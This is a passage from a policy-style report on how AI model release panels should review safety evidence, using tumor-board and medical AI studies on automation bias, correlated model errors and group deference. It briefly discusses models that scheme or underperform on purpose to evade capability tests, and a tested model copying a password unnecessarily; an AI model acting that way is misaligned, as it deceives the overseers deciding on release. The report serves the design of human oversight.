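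One reader's alarm should be enough to trigger further work if the possible harm is severe by the definition in the file, or impossible for the developer to reverse. The reader must also point to specific evidence or name a test that could settle the question. "I don't trust this model" does not qualify, though the reader can still argue it at the meeting. For smaller or reversible faults, the panel can follow the majority.

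In the earlier example of the coding model for 2,000 engineers, two readers find nothing serious. The third, a security specialist, notices that in two test runs the model copied a password into a file unnecessarily. Under majority rule, the panel might approve the model with a note. This procedure instead gives an engineer who has not yet given an opinion five working days to repeat the test on a copy of the payment software, with the specialist's help. The model stays in its current stage until the engineer reports.

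If the engineer reproduces the problem, the panel can discuss a confirmed result, and the specialist no longer has to persuade the others alone. If the engineer cannot reproduce it, the panel may dismiss the alarm but should record why and have the developer monitor how the model handles passwords during the 90 days of approval. The five-day limit is a starting point, since nobody has tested this procedure on AI releases. A panel should extend it when the test needs more time and shorten it when delay would be dangerous, as it was for the cancer patient whose tumor bled.

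## Adding AI reviewers to the panel

The blind reading procedure calls for at least two experts on every type of severe harm, but few people qualify. An AI reviewer could read the whole file overnight, including thousands of pages of test logs that no human member will open. It would be worth adding if it caught faults that people miss and if the other members could tell when to disregard it. Hospitals have begun to collect evidence on both points.

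### Agreement with tumor boards

To compare a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) with a tumor board, most researchers give it the files of patients the board has already discussed and count how often it recommends the same treatment. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients, and 29 of the studies used the board's decision as the standard. Agreement reached 94% for common cancers with clear guidelines, such as breast and prostate cancer, but was between 20% and 60% for complex cases of sarcoma, a rare and varied group of cancers. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but the pattern is a problem for a release panel because the models did best on the patients who least needed a board.

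High agreement can also be weak evidence of good judgment. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026), several models agreed with a board for liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. That board chose chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions, so a program that recommended chemotherapy in every case would have agreed with it 72% of the time. Similarly, if a release panel approves nine models out of ten, an AI reviewer that approves everything will agree with it 90% of the time.

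The board may also be wrong. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared both the board and GPT-5.4 with the German treatment guidelines. The model was given the guideline documents and the records of 30 patients who had just had surgery. The model and the board each followed the guidelines fully in 21 cases, but the two sets of cases were not identical.

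| | Board followed the guidelines | Board departed from them |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guidelines | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed from them | 4 | 5 |

A study that treated the board's decisions as correct would have counted the model as wrong in the four cases where only the model followed the guidelines. But the model wasn't necessarily right in those cases, because a board may have a good reason to depart from the guidelines, such as a patient's frailty, and nobody checked how these patients fared.

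Krollmann and colleagues also ran each case three times on different days, and all three runs agreed in only 68% of comparisons. They used the majority answer but warn that doing so can hide a reasonable minority view that a real board would have discussed. A panel should run an AI reviewer several times and show members every answer.

### A trial in a working board

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, 2026) tested AI in a live board at the university hospital in Mainz, Germany. For each of 17 patients, the board discussed the case and decided as usual, without knowing in advance that it was part of the study. Members saw the recommendations of two small models, which ran on an ordinary laptop, only after the board had decided. The state medical association's ethics committee insisted on this order so that the AI could correct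 an oversight but not steer the decision.

The board changed one of the 17 recommendations after one of the models pointed out a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of useful corrections could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%. Members judged the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. For example, the models sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy that the documents mentioned.

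Much stronger models were available in 2026, so those hazard rates are probably too pessimistic for a release panel. The kind of help the AI gave is more informative than the rate, because it suggested no better treatment but did flag an unfinished item in the file. In a larger study, *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (2026), clinicians also found models better at handling the file than at making recommendations. Average ratings by hospital ranged from 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5 for the AI's case summaries and from 2.0 to 3.6 for its recommendations.

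### The Swedish mammography trial

None of these studies measured whether patients did better, but a Swedish breast screening trial did. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

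| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had less to read. Interim results had put the saving at 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

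The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect the detection of slow-growing cancers that a later screening would have found or that would never have harmed the woman. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. Between screenings, about 82 cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the AI system was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it did.

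In the Swedish program, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software mainly directed the second reader's time. A release panel could use AI in the same way to choose which test logs a second expert should read. But the Swedish program also let the software remove a reader. Showing that this was safe took a randomized trial with about 106,000 women, and no developer will release enough models to run a trial like that.

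### Pooling human and AI diagnoses

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best case for an AI reviewer. The researchers took 2,133 written cases and more than 40,000 doctors' answers from an online platform where doctors practice diagnosis, and gave the cases to five language models. Each doctor or model supplied a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted doctors' points based on the accuracy of doctors as a group, and each model's points based on that model's accuracy. They then chose the diagnosis with the highest total.

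Groups that combined doctors and models outperformed individual doctors, individual models, groups of only doctors and groups of only models. Adding a single doctor improved even the best model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Combining them helped because doctors and models failed on different cases. The right diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor had named it in a substantial share of those cases.

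Two features of the study limit what a panel can learn from it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a more accurate model leaves fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct. The doctors and models also formed their opinions separately, and a formula combined them, so the doctors never saw the AI's answers.

The gain often shrinks when one person consults the AI and then writes the final answer. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, summarized in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that human-AI teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 70 American doctors, who scored 75% on difficult cases with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with a customized version of GPT-4. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), but its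 lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant.

So a panel should collect the AI's answer separately and set it beside the others, where everyone can see any disagreement. It shouldn't just ask one member to take the AI's report into account.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgment or the evidence should have overruled it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

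| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost almost half its accuracy. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, a panel whose AI reviewer has been right about the first few models will be in much the same position as these radiologists were after ten mammograms.

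Other trials report far less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), but the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264. In 12 of those 120 (10%), a pathologist gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The 0.6% figure is low mainly because this AI seldom erred, so it is little help in predicting the harm from an AI reviewer whose error rate is unknown.

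People can also make the opposite mistake and give AI too little weight, which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard calls automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* recounts a lecture in which he described a study of 227 radiologists. An AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but seeing its output didn't improve their performance on average because they gave it too little weight. A general warning to be skeptical of AI would worsen this neglect, while general encouragement to trust AI would worsen automation bias.

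Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw pictures showing what the AI had relied on. It also cites a study in which written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although many of the explanations contained errors. Members of a release panel need something they can check, such as the line in a log where a fault appears.

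### Whether the AI answers first

Everett and colleagues also randomized the order. One group of doctors saw the AI's opinion before answering, while the other answered first, then saw it and could revise. Overall scores didn't differ significantly (85% and 82%), but on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine percentage points higher.

Relying on the AI usually helped in this trial because the AI was more accurate than the typical doctor, so the result conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to form opinions independently. In the Dratsch experiment, relying on wrong suggestions made readers much less accurate. People who show the AI's answer first are betting that it is better than the judgment of those reading it, and a release panel has no record of past cases to base that bet on.

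The second group, who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, still got most of the benefit. After they saw it, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Because the doctors had already given their own answers, the researchers could also see which changes the AI had caused.

The trial also revealed a problem the researchers had not planned to study. In the second group, doctors pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it evidently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor in that group who took the AI's agreement as confirmation was partly seeing their own answer repeated.

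Human readers and AI reviewers therefore have to be blinded to each other's assessments, and an instruction in the prompt is not enough to blind the AI. The coordinator should give the AI reviewer the case file in a fresh session and withhold everything that human readers don't see at this stage.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The value of adding another AI reviewer to a panel depends on whether it errs on different cases from the others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

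More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A panel made up of the best model from each of three developers may therefore have less variety than expected. Some of this overlap comes from the questions rather than the models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong in the same way. Some wrong answers are also easier to mistake for the right one, for people as well as models.

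Newer tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. Shared error doesn't explain the whole gap, because the weaker models could outvote the best one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

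Confidence also doesn't separate the right answers from the shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and most of the errors that the two model families shared were high-confidence. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

A person usually adds more variety to a panel than another model does. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with doctors, and that the difference was largest when both were wrong.

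Panels can measure how much two models' errors overlap before choosing reviewers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the number of comparisons in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two candidate reviewers each fail 20 of 100 test questions. They have 12 failed questions in common, and give the same wrong answer to each of those. At least one model fails on 28 questions, so the ratio is 12/28, or 43%. If their errors were independent, they would both fail on about four questions, and the ratio would be at most 4/36, or 11%. The test questions should resemble the panel's work, e.g., short case files into which an expert has inserted a known fault.

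### Reviewers from the same developer

The easiest AI reviewer for a developer to supply is another of its own models. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. This difference is modest, so choosing a reviewer from another company leaves most of the shared error in place.

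Shared errors matter more when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers in place of the official answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Some judges overrated models from their own company much more. This overrating can happen without favoritism toward related models, so an instruction to be impartial won't correct it.

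The judges also *underrated* models more accurate than themselves, because they could not recognize correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. A release panel will often have this problem, because the model under review may be the most capable in existence. An older AI reviewer may dismiss a real finding in the file as an error, or fail to see that an attack described in a log would work.

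The only reviewer guaranteed to match the new model's ability is the model itself. A developer could ask it to comment on its own safety assessment, which might expose a badly designed test or a claim that the logs don't support. The panel could use any such criticism once a person had confirmed it. Praise would be worth almost nothing, because any tendency to underperform in tests that the model had learned in training could also shape its review, and a blind spot that let a fault through in development would probably recur when it read the evidence.

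Common ownership also lets the company that wants to release the model adjust the reviewer's training, its instructions and the number of times it runs. At a minimum, the panel should choose the reviewer, write the instructions and keep every output. It should use a model from another developer, and remember that this developer may be a competitor.

### Fifty simulated experts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a more ambitious use of AI, which is to replace the experts in the Delphi method with copies of a language model. In this traditional way of making estimates, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Safety cases often need such estimates because they depend on guesses about the future, such as whether a company's executives would shut down a profitable model in an emergency.

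The exercise works as follows:

1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each receive one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.
2. Each copy reads the question and gives a probability. A setting that makes the output more random keeps the answers from being identical.
3. A program calculates the average and the spread (standard deviation). If the spread is below ten percentage points, the exercise ends.
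4. Otherwise every copy receives a summary of the round and answers again, for up to five rounds.
5. The final estimate is a weighted average, which gives more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

The team tried this on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about events after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. But they were also less extreme, and calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events will happen.

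The team then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about a published safety case template was justified. Over ten repeat runs, the estimates for each doubt varied by only four to seven percentage points. For example, the simulated panel's estimate of the chance that developers have too little incentive to shut a model down was 67%, give or take six points. Barrett and colleagues present this repeatability as the method's main advantage. An outsider can rerun the program, and human experts would be slower, more expensive and harder to reassemble.

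But a repeatable answer can be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose each copy's error combines a shared part, typically 18 points, that comes from the model's training with an individual part, typically 9 points. Averaging 50 copies shrinks the individual part to 9/√50, or about 1.3 points, but doesn't change the shared part. Repeat runs would then differ by about 1.3 points, even though their answers were typically off by 18. Calling one copy an economist and another a policy analyst gives them different instructions, but they all learned from the same data. The weighting rule makes the problem worse by giving more weight to copies that stick to their first answer, whether or not it was right.

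The estimates are also too imprecise for their purpose. The same paper describes part of a safety case with seven independent components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), while 95% confidence in each would give only 70% overall. The estimates vary by four to seven points from run to run, so they cannot distinguish 99.3% from 95%.

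Seven of the eight doubts received probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models might scheme and get around the training meant to reveal their abilities, received 19%. A panel should least want to depend on a language model's opinion on this question, though 19% may be a fair estimate and one low number doesn't prove bias.

Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing human experts with simulated ones, which would bring in some different errors. A release panel could also use the exercise to collect doubts and ignore the probabilities, because a person can assess a doubt on its merits regardless of its source.

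### Persuasive arguments and confident guesses

An AI reviewer that takes part in the discussion may persuade the panel even when it is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study did not involve technical panels, and specialists may be harder to persuade about their own subject. But AI's skill at persuasion doesn't depend on its being right, and an AI reviewer can keep producing fluent replies to every objection long after the human reviewers have run out of time.

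A panel can remove most of this advantage by keeping the AI out of the debate. The AI reviewer should submit the same short form as everyone else, with the same length limit, and a human member should present any of its points that need discussion. If members have a question for the AI, the coordinator can put it in writing and attach the answer to the record.

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm ran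 some of these models at different effort settings. The rate also ignores the questions a model gets right, so a model that guesses often may still know more than one that rarely does.

A confident guess does more harm on a release panel than an answer left blank. Each member uses the reading form to list what they did not check or aren't qualified to judge, and a model that guesses half the time when it doesn't know will leave things off that list. The coordinator can test for this by asking about something the file doesn't contain, such as the result of a test the developer never ran, and should reject any model that describes the result.

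### File checker, blinded reader or voting member

The evidence is strongest for using AI to check files. This kind of help changed a decision in Mainz, and a person can verify each finding in minutes. For the coding model for 2,000 engineers, an AI checker should notice that the "Setting" entry contains only "internal use", that two tests have no results yet, or that the failure rate in a summary is lower than in the logs. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of the coordinator's time. The greater danger is that the coordinator stops looking once the AI has marked a file complete, so the coordinator should go through the checklist before running the AI.

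The pooled diagnoses in Zöller and colleagues' study also provide reasonable support for adding an AI as another blinded reader. It should supplement the two human experts for each type of harm without replacing either. The panel would run it several times in fresh sessions and release its forms together with everyone else's. In the coding example, once the security specialist had spotted the copied password in two test runs, an AI reader could search every log for similar incidents and perhaps find nine more.

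A panel should treat an AI reviewer's alarms and approvals differently. If an alarm points to a specific log entry, an engineer can check it, so it can trigger further work under the same rule as an alarm from a human member. A finding of no problems should never shorten the review. The Swedish screening program could let software decide when to skip the second reader because a very large trial had measured the consequences, and no release panel has comparable evidence.

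No study in this report supports giving an AI reviewer a vote. Three AI votes from similar models could be one opinion counted three times, and whoever chose the models would have some control over the result. A human member can be questioned in public about a decision, or lose a professional reputation over it. The panel should record the AI's recommendation next to the vote, and where the two differ, the chair should write down why.

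## Keeping senior members from dominating the discussion

By the time a release panel meets, its members have read one another's forms and the AI reviewer's answers. Discussion can still bring out facts that nobody wrote down, but it can also let the most senior members settle the question early, because others may stop raising doubts once they know what those members think. Researchers have filmed tumor boards and counted who speaks, which gives a rough picture of the imbalance.

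### Who speaks at a tumor board

Surgeons made 47% of the contributions on average in the 24 English tumor board discussions described earlier (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, 2023).

| Share of contributions | Breast | Colorectal | Gynecological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 39% | 63% | 40% |
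| Oncologists | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Radiologists | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| Pathologists | 13% | 5% | 21% |
| Specialist nurses | 4% | 15% | 10% |
| Coordinators | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |

The paper's abstract gives nurses 4% of the speaking time and coordinators 1%, but the 4% comes from the breast team alone, and nurses averaged about 10% across the three teams. The figures also seem to count contributions, not minutes, because each group's share in the detailed results equals the exchanges it started plus the responses it gave.

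A large share of the discussion doesn't prove that surgeons dominated it. They usually presented the patient, so they had more to say. In the colorectal team, 43% of all exchanges began with a surgeon's question, such as "Did you see anything on the PET?" Such questions add to the surgeons' total even though they draw on a colleague's knowledge. The surgeons' share also depends on how many of them are on the team. The breast team had four surgeons and one pathologist, and the pathologist contributed more than the average surgeon.

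Members with a small share of the discussion can still influence its outcome. In one case, the breast team was about to reassure and discharge a patient with a benign abscess when a nurse asked, "Does anyone want to see the abscess?" The team talked for three more minutes and decided on a clinical review instead. The nurse's question changed the plan but added little to the nurses' 4% share of the discussion.

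*The cancer multi-disciplinary team from the co-ordinators' perspective* reports a British survey in which coordinators judged whose opinions carry weight in treatment decisions. They put surgeons first, then oncologists and radiologists, with pathologists and nurses further down and themselves last. That order is close to the one in the table, but it reflects only the coordinators' impressions.

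### Leadership in 72 breast cancer teams

Haward, Amir and colleagues (2003), in *Breast cancer teams*, examined whether a team's staffing and leadership were related to how well it worked. They surveyed 548 members of 72 English teams from a random sample. Sixty-one teams also supplied clinical data, and the researchers gave each of these one point for each of seven measures of care on which it was in the better half.

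Teams with a higher proportion of nurses scored better, as did teams that treated more new patients for the staff time they had. Teams with more nurses also did fewer open surgical biopsies, which were being replaced by methods more acceptable to patients. Haward and colleagues think the nurses influenced the surgeons. But the researchers did not record what nurses said in meetings, and well-run hospitals may simply employ more nurses.

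Members also reported which professions led the team's clinical discussions. The more professions they named, the higher the team's ratings for participation, attention to quality and overall effectiveness. Teams with a single clear leader had lower ratings for audit, research and support for innovation. Teams with unclear or disputed leadership did worst.

These leadership results come from members' own ratings. Someone who enjoys working in a team may rate both its leadership and its effectiveness highly, which would create a correlation between the two. The results support letting different experts lead on different subjects, as long as everyone knows who is running the meeting.

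### Why members keep doubts to themselves

Junior staff often expect that objecting will achieve nothing. For *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making*, Choi, Mhaimeed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 residents (doctors still training in their specialty) about hospital teams in Qatar. All but two could readily recall a case of groupthink, in which team members suppress their own opinions, and in every case they had gone along with the consultant, the senior doctor in charge. One resident said "you try not to disrupt the group with an individual thought". Others described consultants who wanted to hear from them. The researchers had asked specifically about poor decisions, so the interviews can't show how often this happens.

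People in less powerful professions look for support before speaking up. Rogers, De Brún and McAuliffe (2023) interviewed healthcare staff in Ireland for *Exploring healthcare staff narratives to gain an in-depth understanding*. Some of the allied health staff, such as physiotherapists and social workers, said they needed "backup" from other professions to strengthen their voice. A midwife had learned to use more medical terms so that colleagues would accept that she knew her subject.

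*Barriers to Voice Behavior in Online and Hybrid Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* (Kee, van der Burgt and colleagues, 2026) draws on observations of 24 meetings about brain tumors at two Dutch hospitals and interviews with members. At one hospital, nurses and junior doctors used to scan the room for allies. A participant who doubted a surgeon's plan would look at the pathologist across the table and speak up if the pathologist's eye contact suggested agreement. After the meetings moved online, members could no longer exchange these glances.

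The other hospital held hybrid meetings, with groups in two locations. Members in the room without the chair had to wait for someone to switch on their microphone, and by then the discussion had often moved on. Even neurosurgeons kept their smaller objections to themselves. In the English study, the colorectal team's oncologist and pathologist also joined remotely, by video. They contributed far less than their counterparts on the other two teams, although a single team isn't enough evidence to conclude that video was the cause.

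Release panels could easily repeat this problem if company staff sit together in a room and the outside experts join by video. The most independent members would then have the most trouble interrupting. Kee and colleagues suggest that everyone join online in such cases. Putting everyone in one room would also work, and would let members exchange glances again.

Some people stay silent because they think their information is unimportant. Horlait, De Regge and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring non-physician care professionals’ roles in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, spoke to 32 Belgian nurses, psychologists, social workers and data managers. All the social workers and most of the psychologists described their role in the meetings as passive, and some participants believed that what they knew about a patient would add nothing to the decision. These members need to know which facts the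 meeting lacks, and a friendlier chair would not help them much.

### Facts that only one member holds

Silence is most harmful when the right answer depends on facts spread across different people, which psychologists call a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* sets out the usual structure, with two candidates and three judges. The table below applies the same arithmetic to a panel of three choosing between a full and a limited release.

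| | Known to all three | Known to one member each | What each member sees | Complete picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 3 points for | 6 points against | 3 for, 2 against | 3 for, 6 against |
| Limited release | 3 points against | 6 points for | 2 for, 3 against | 6 for, 3 against |

If the points matter equally, limited release is clearly better, yet every member arrives favoring full release. They agree at once, and agreeing makes them more confident. More votes would not help, because each member has honestly drawn the wrong conclusion from what they know.

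Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, studied 24 medical teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Every team diagnosed two invented cases. Beforehand, each member watched a different version of a recorded interview with an actor playing the patient. Some facts appeared in all three versions and others in only one. In half of the cases, the team needed facts that had appeared in only one version to reach the right diagnosis.

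The teams mentioned shared facts significantly more often than facts known to only one member, and they gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often in the hidden-profile cases. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), which reports a related experiment with three-person teams, found that shared facts also came up earlier. Teams that mentioned more of the unshared facts diagnosed more accurately, but mentioning more shared facts made no difference.

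The effect is large in other settings. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when key information was split among members, a setup called a hidden profile, than when everyone had all of it. But researchers design these problems to mislead people, and nobody knows how often a real tumor board or release panel faces one.

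Probability explains part of the pattern. Suppose each of six members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all six know comes up about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶), and a fact that only one knows comes up 40% of the time. Suppose one member is a junior engineer whose chance of mentioning a fact drops to 10% when an executive is in the room. The shared fact still comes up 93% of the time, so the discussion seems just as thorough to everyone else, but the chance of hearing a fact that only the engineer knows has fallen from 40% to 10%.

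Memory adds to the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, note from earlier research that members may have too much information to remember and tend to recall the facts that favor the option they already prefer. Even a confident member may therefore forget a crucial fact.

### When a senior member deserves more weight

Equal speaking time would be a poor target. Senior members often know more, and in the skin biopsy study one dermatopathologist made fewer errors than a group of general pathologists. Somebody also has to take responsibility, and staff of all kinds told Rogers and colleagues that this made hierarchy necessary. A nurse recalled a consultant who treated everyone as equals and was criticized by colleagues for never making a decision. *How do cultural elements shape speak up behavior* even lists "functional hierarchy" among six cultural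 themes that help people speak up.

Seniority doesn't guarantee a better answer. Harvard's *Pooling doctors' diagnoses could improve accuracy* describes a study that combined doctors' separate diagnoses. Individual doctors were right 62.5% of the time, pairs 75.1% and groups of nine 85.6%. Groups also outperformed specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a 2019 review by Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, reports that participants' experience did not significantly affect accuracy in the experiment by Christensen and colleagues. That experiment had only 24 teams, so it could have missed a modest effect, but even experienced members can't take into account facts they haven't heard.

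A panel can look for deference by checking whether a member's influence stays within that member's subject. A virologist should carry extra weight on whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. If colleagues also follow the virologist on network security, they are probably responding to status. They are probably doing the same if an executive's view prevails on every subject.

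The reasons members give for changing their minds can also show whether they were responding to new evidence or deferring to a senior colleague. Someone else can check a reason like "The virologist pointed out that step four needs equipment the test ignored." "She has done this for 20 years" may be a sensible reason to trust her on virology, but it adds no new evidence about the model.

To help distinguish members persuaded by arguments from those deferring to reputation, the coordinator can first circulate the forms without names. After members revise their opinions, the coordinator adds the names and lets them revise again. Changes made before the names are added must come mostly from the arguments, while later changes may come from reputation. The method is imperfect, because colleagues will often recognize the virologist's form, and a panel makes too few decisions for reliable statistics.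 But if four members switch sides only after learning which form came from the chair, the panel should ask them why.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Collecting written judgments before discussion has the best support. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, clinicians assessed cases and could then revise their answers. Those who reconsidered alone improved from 76.8% to 79.3% accuracy, and those who shared information through a structured network improved from 76.3% to 81.3%. Clinicians working alone therefore gained half as much as those in the network. Members of a release panel should have time to reconsider their own judgments before they see anyone else's form.

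Written verdicts alone will not uncover a hidden profile. In the example with three members, all three would recommend full release on their forms. Each would also list only the most serious fault, as the reading form requires, so only three of the six points against release would come out. The form also needs a question about what the reader knows that other members may not. The coordinator can combine the answers into one list and leave out the recommendations. A voting rule can't replace this list. Simultaneous voting, as at the US Food and Drug Administration, stops advisers from following each other's votes, but it comes too late to reveal a missing fact.

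The panel can also assign each important set of facts to a member, who must present them whether or not anyone asks. This should help members like the Belgian social workers, who did not think the meeting needed their information. The experimental support is suggestive. Radcliffe and colleagues report that diagnoses improved when researchers told teams to share what they knew. However, the abstract of the 1998 experiment mentions no such instruction and says only that teams that pooled more unshared facts were more accurate. Other members may stop reading a section once it is assigned to someone, so the rule of two expert readers for each severe harm should still apply.

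In the interviews, the Qatari residents rarely challenged a consultant who had already decided, which is a reason to let junior members speak before senior ones. But the Dutch nurses and junior doctors found it easier to object when they had spotted an ally, and the first person to speak has had no chance to find one. Junior members should therefore speak first only after everyone has read the anonymous forms. A junior engineer who sees their own doubt on someone else's form knows that at least one other person shares it.

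The chair should give an opinion last but ask questions throughout. In the 1998 experiment, team leaders asked more questions and repeated more shared facts than other members did, and they became more likely to repeat unshared facts as the discussion went on. A good chair can repeat an unshared fact to keep the panel from forgetting it. But repetition changed the bias in the teams' diagnoses without making the diagnoses more accurate, so a chair who repeats only the points in favor of release could tilt the decision without stating an opinion. Soukup and colleagues rated all 822 filmed discussions, and those with more questions and answers scored higher, though the scale itself rewards contributions.

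Soukup and colleagues (2023) suggest a trained chair who does not contribute to the case. That would be a large change for hospitals, since two-thirds of the British coordinators said surgeons chaired their meetings. It may be less disruptive than it sounds, because when the usual chair was away, 84% of coordinators thought the meeting went the same and 13% thought it went worse. A release panel could therefore have a deputy chair the meeting whenever the regular chair has worked on the model or reports to someone who has. The deputy needs clear authority over the agenda, because teams with unclear leadership rated themselves badly.

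These studies only indirectly support assigning a critic to argue against the proposal. The critic might be the ally a hesitant member is looking for. But a critic can argue only from known facts, and colleagues may discount objections they know the critic was told to make. The critic would be more useful going through the list of facts known to only one member and asking what each would mean if true.

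### With an executive or lead developer in the room

The people with the most to gain from a release often know the most about the model. As advised earlier, the developer's team should leave before the panel deliberates. This matters most for the lead developer, who can explain a strange test result in a minute but may be hard for a junior colleague to contradict. Panel members who work for the company should be able to send questions to the coordinator in advance, and the coordinator should read them out without saying who sent them.

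Executives are harder to exclude, because in many companies they make the final decision. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who objects in front of an executive may be contradicting someone with a say in their reappointment. Even a silent executive's presence can discourage objections. It is safer for the executive to hear the evidence, leave with the lead developer, and later receive the panel's recommendation and any dissent.

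If the company insists that the executive stay, the executive should not mention a preferred answer or launch date until everyone else has spoken. The chair should then ask whether anyone has changed their mind, and anyone who has should write down why.

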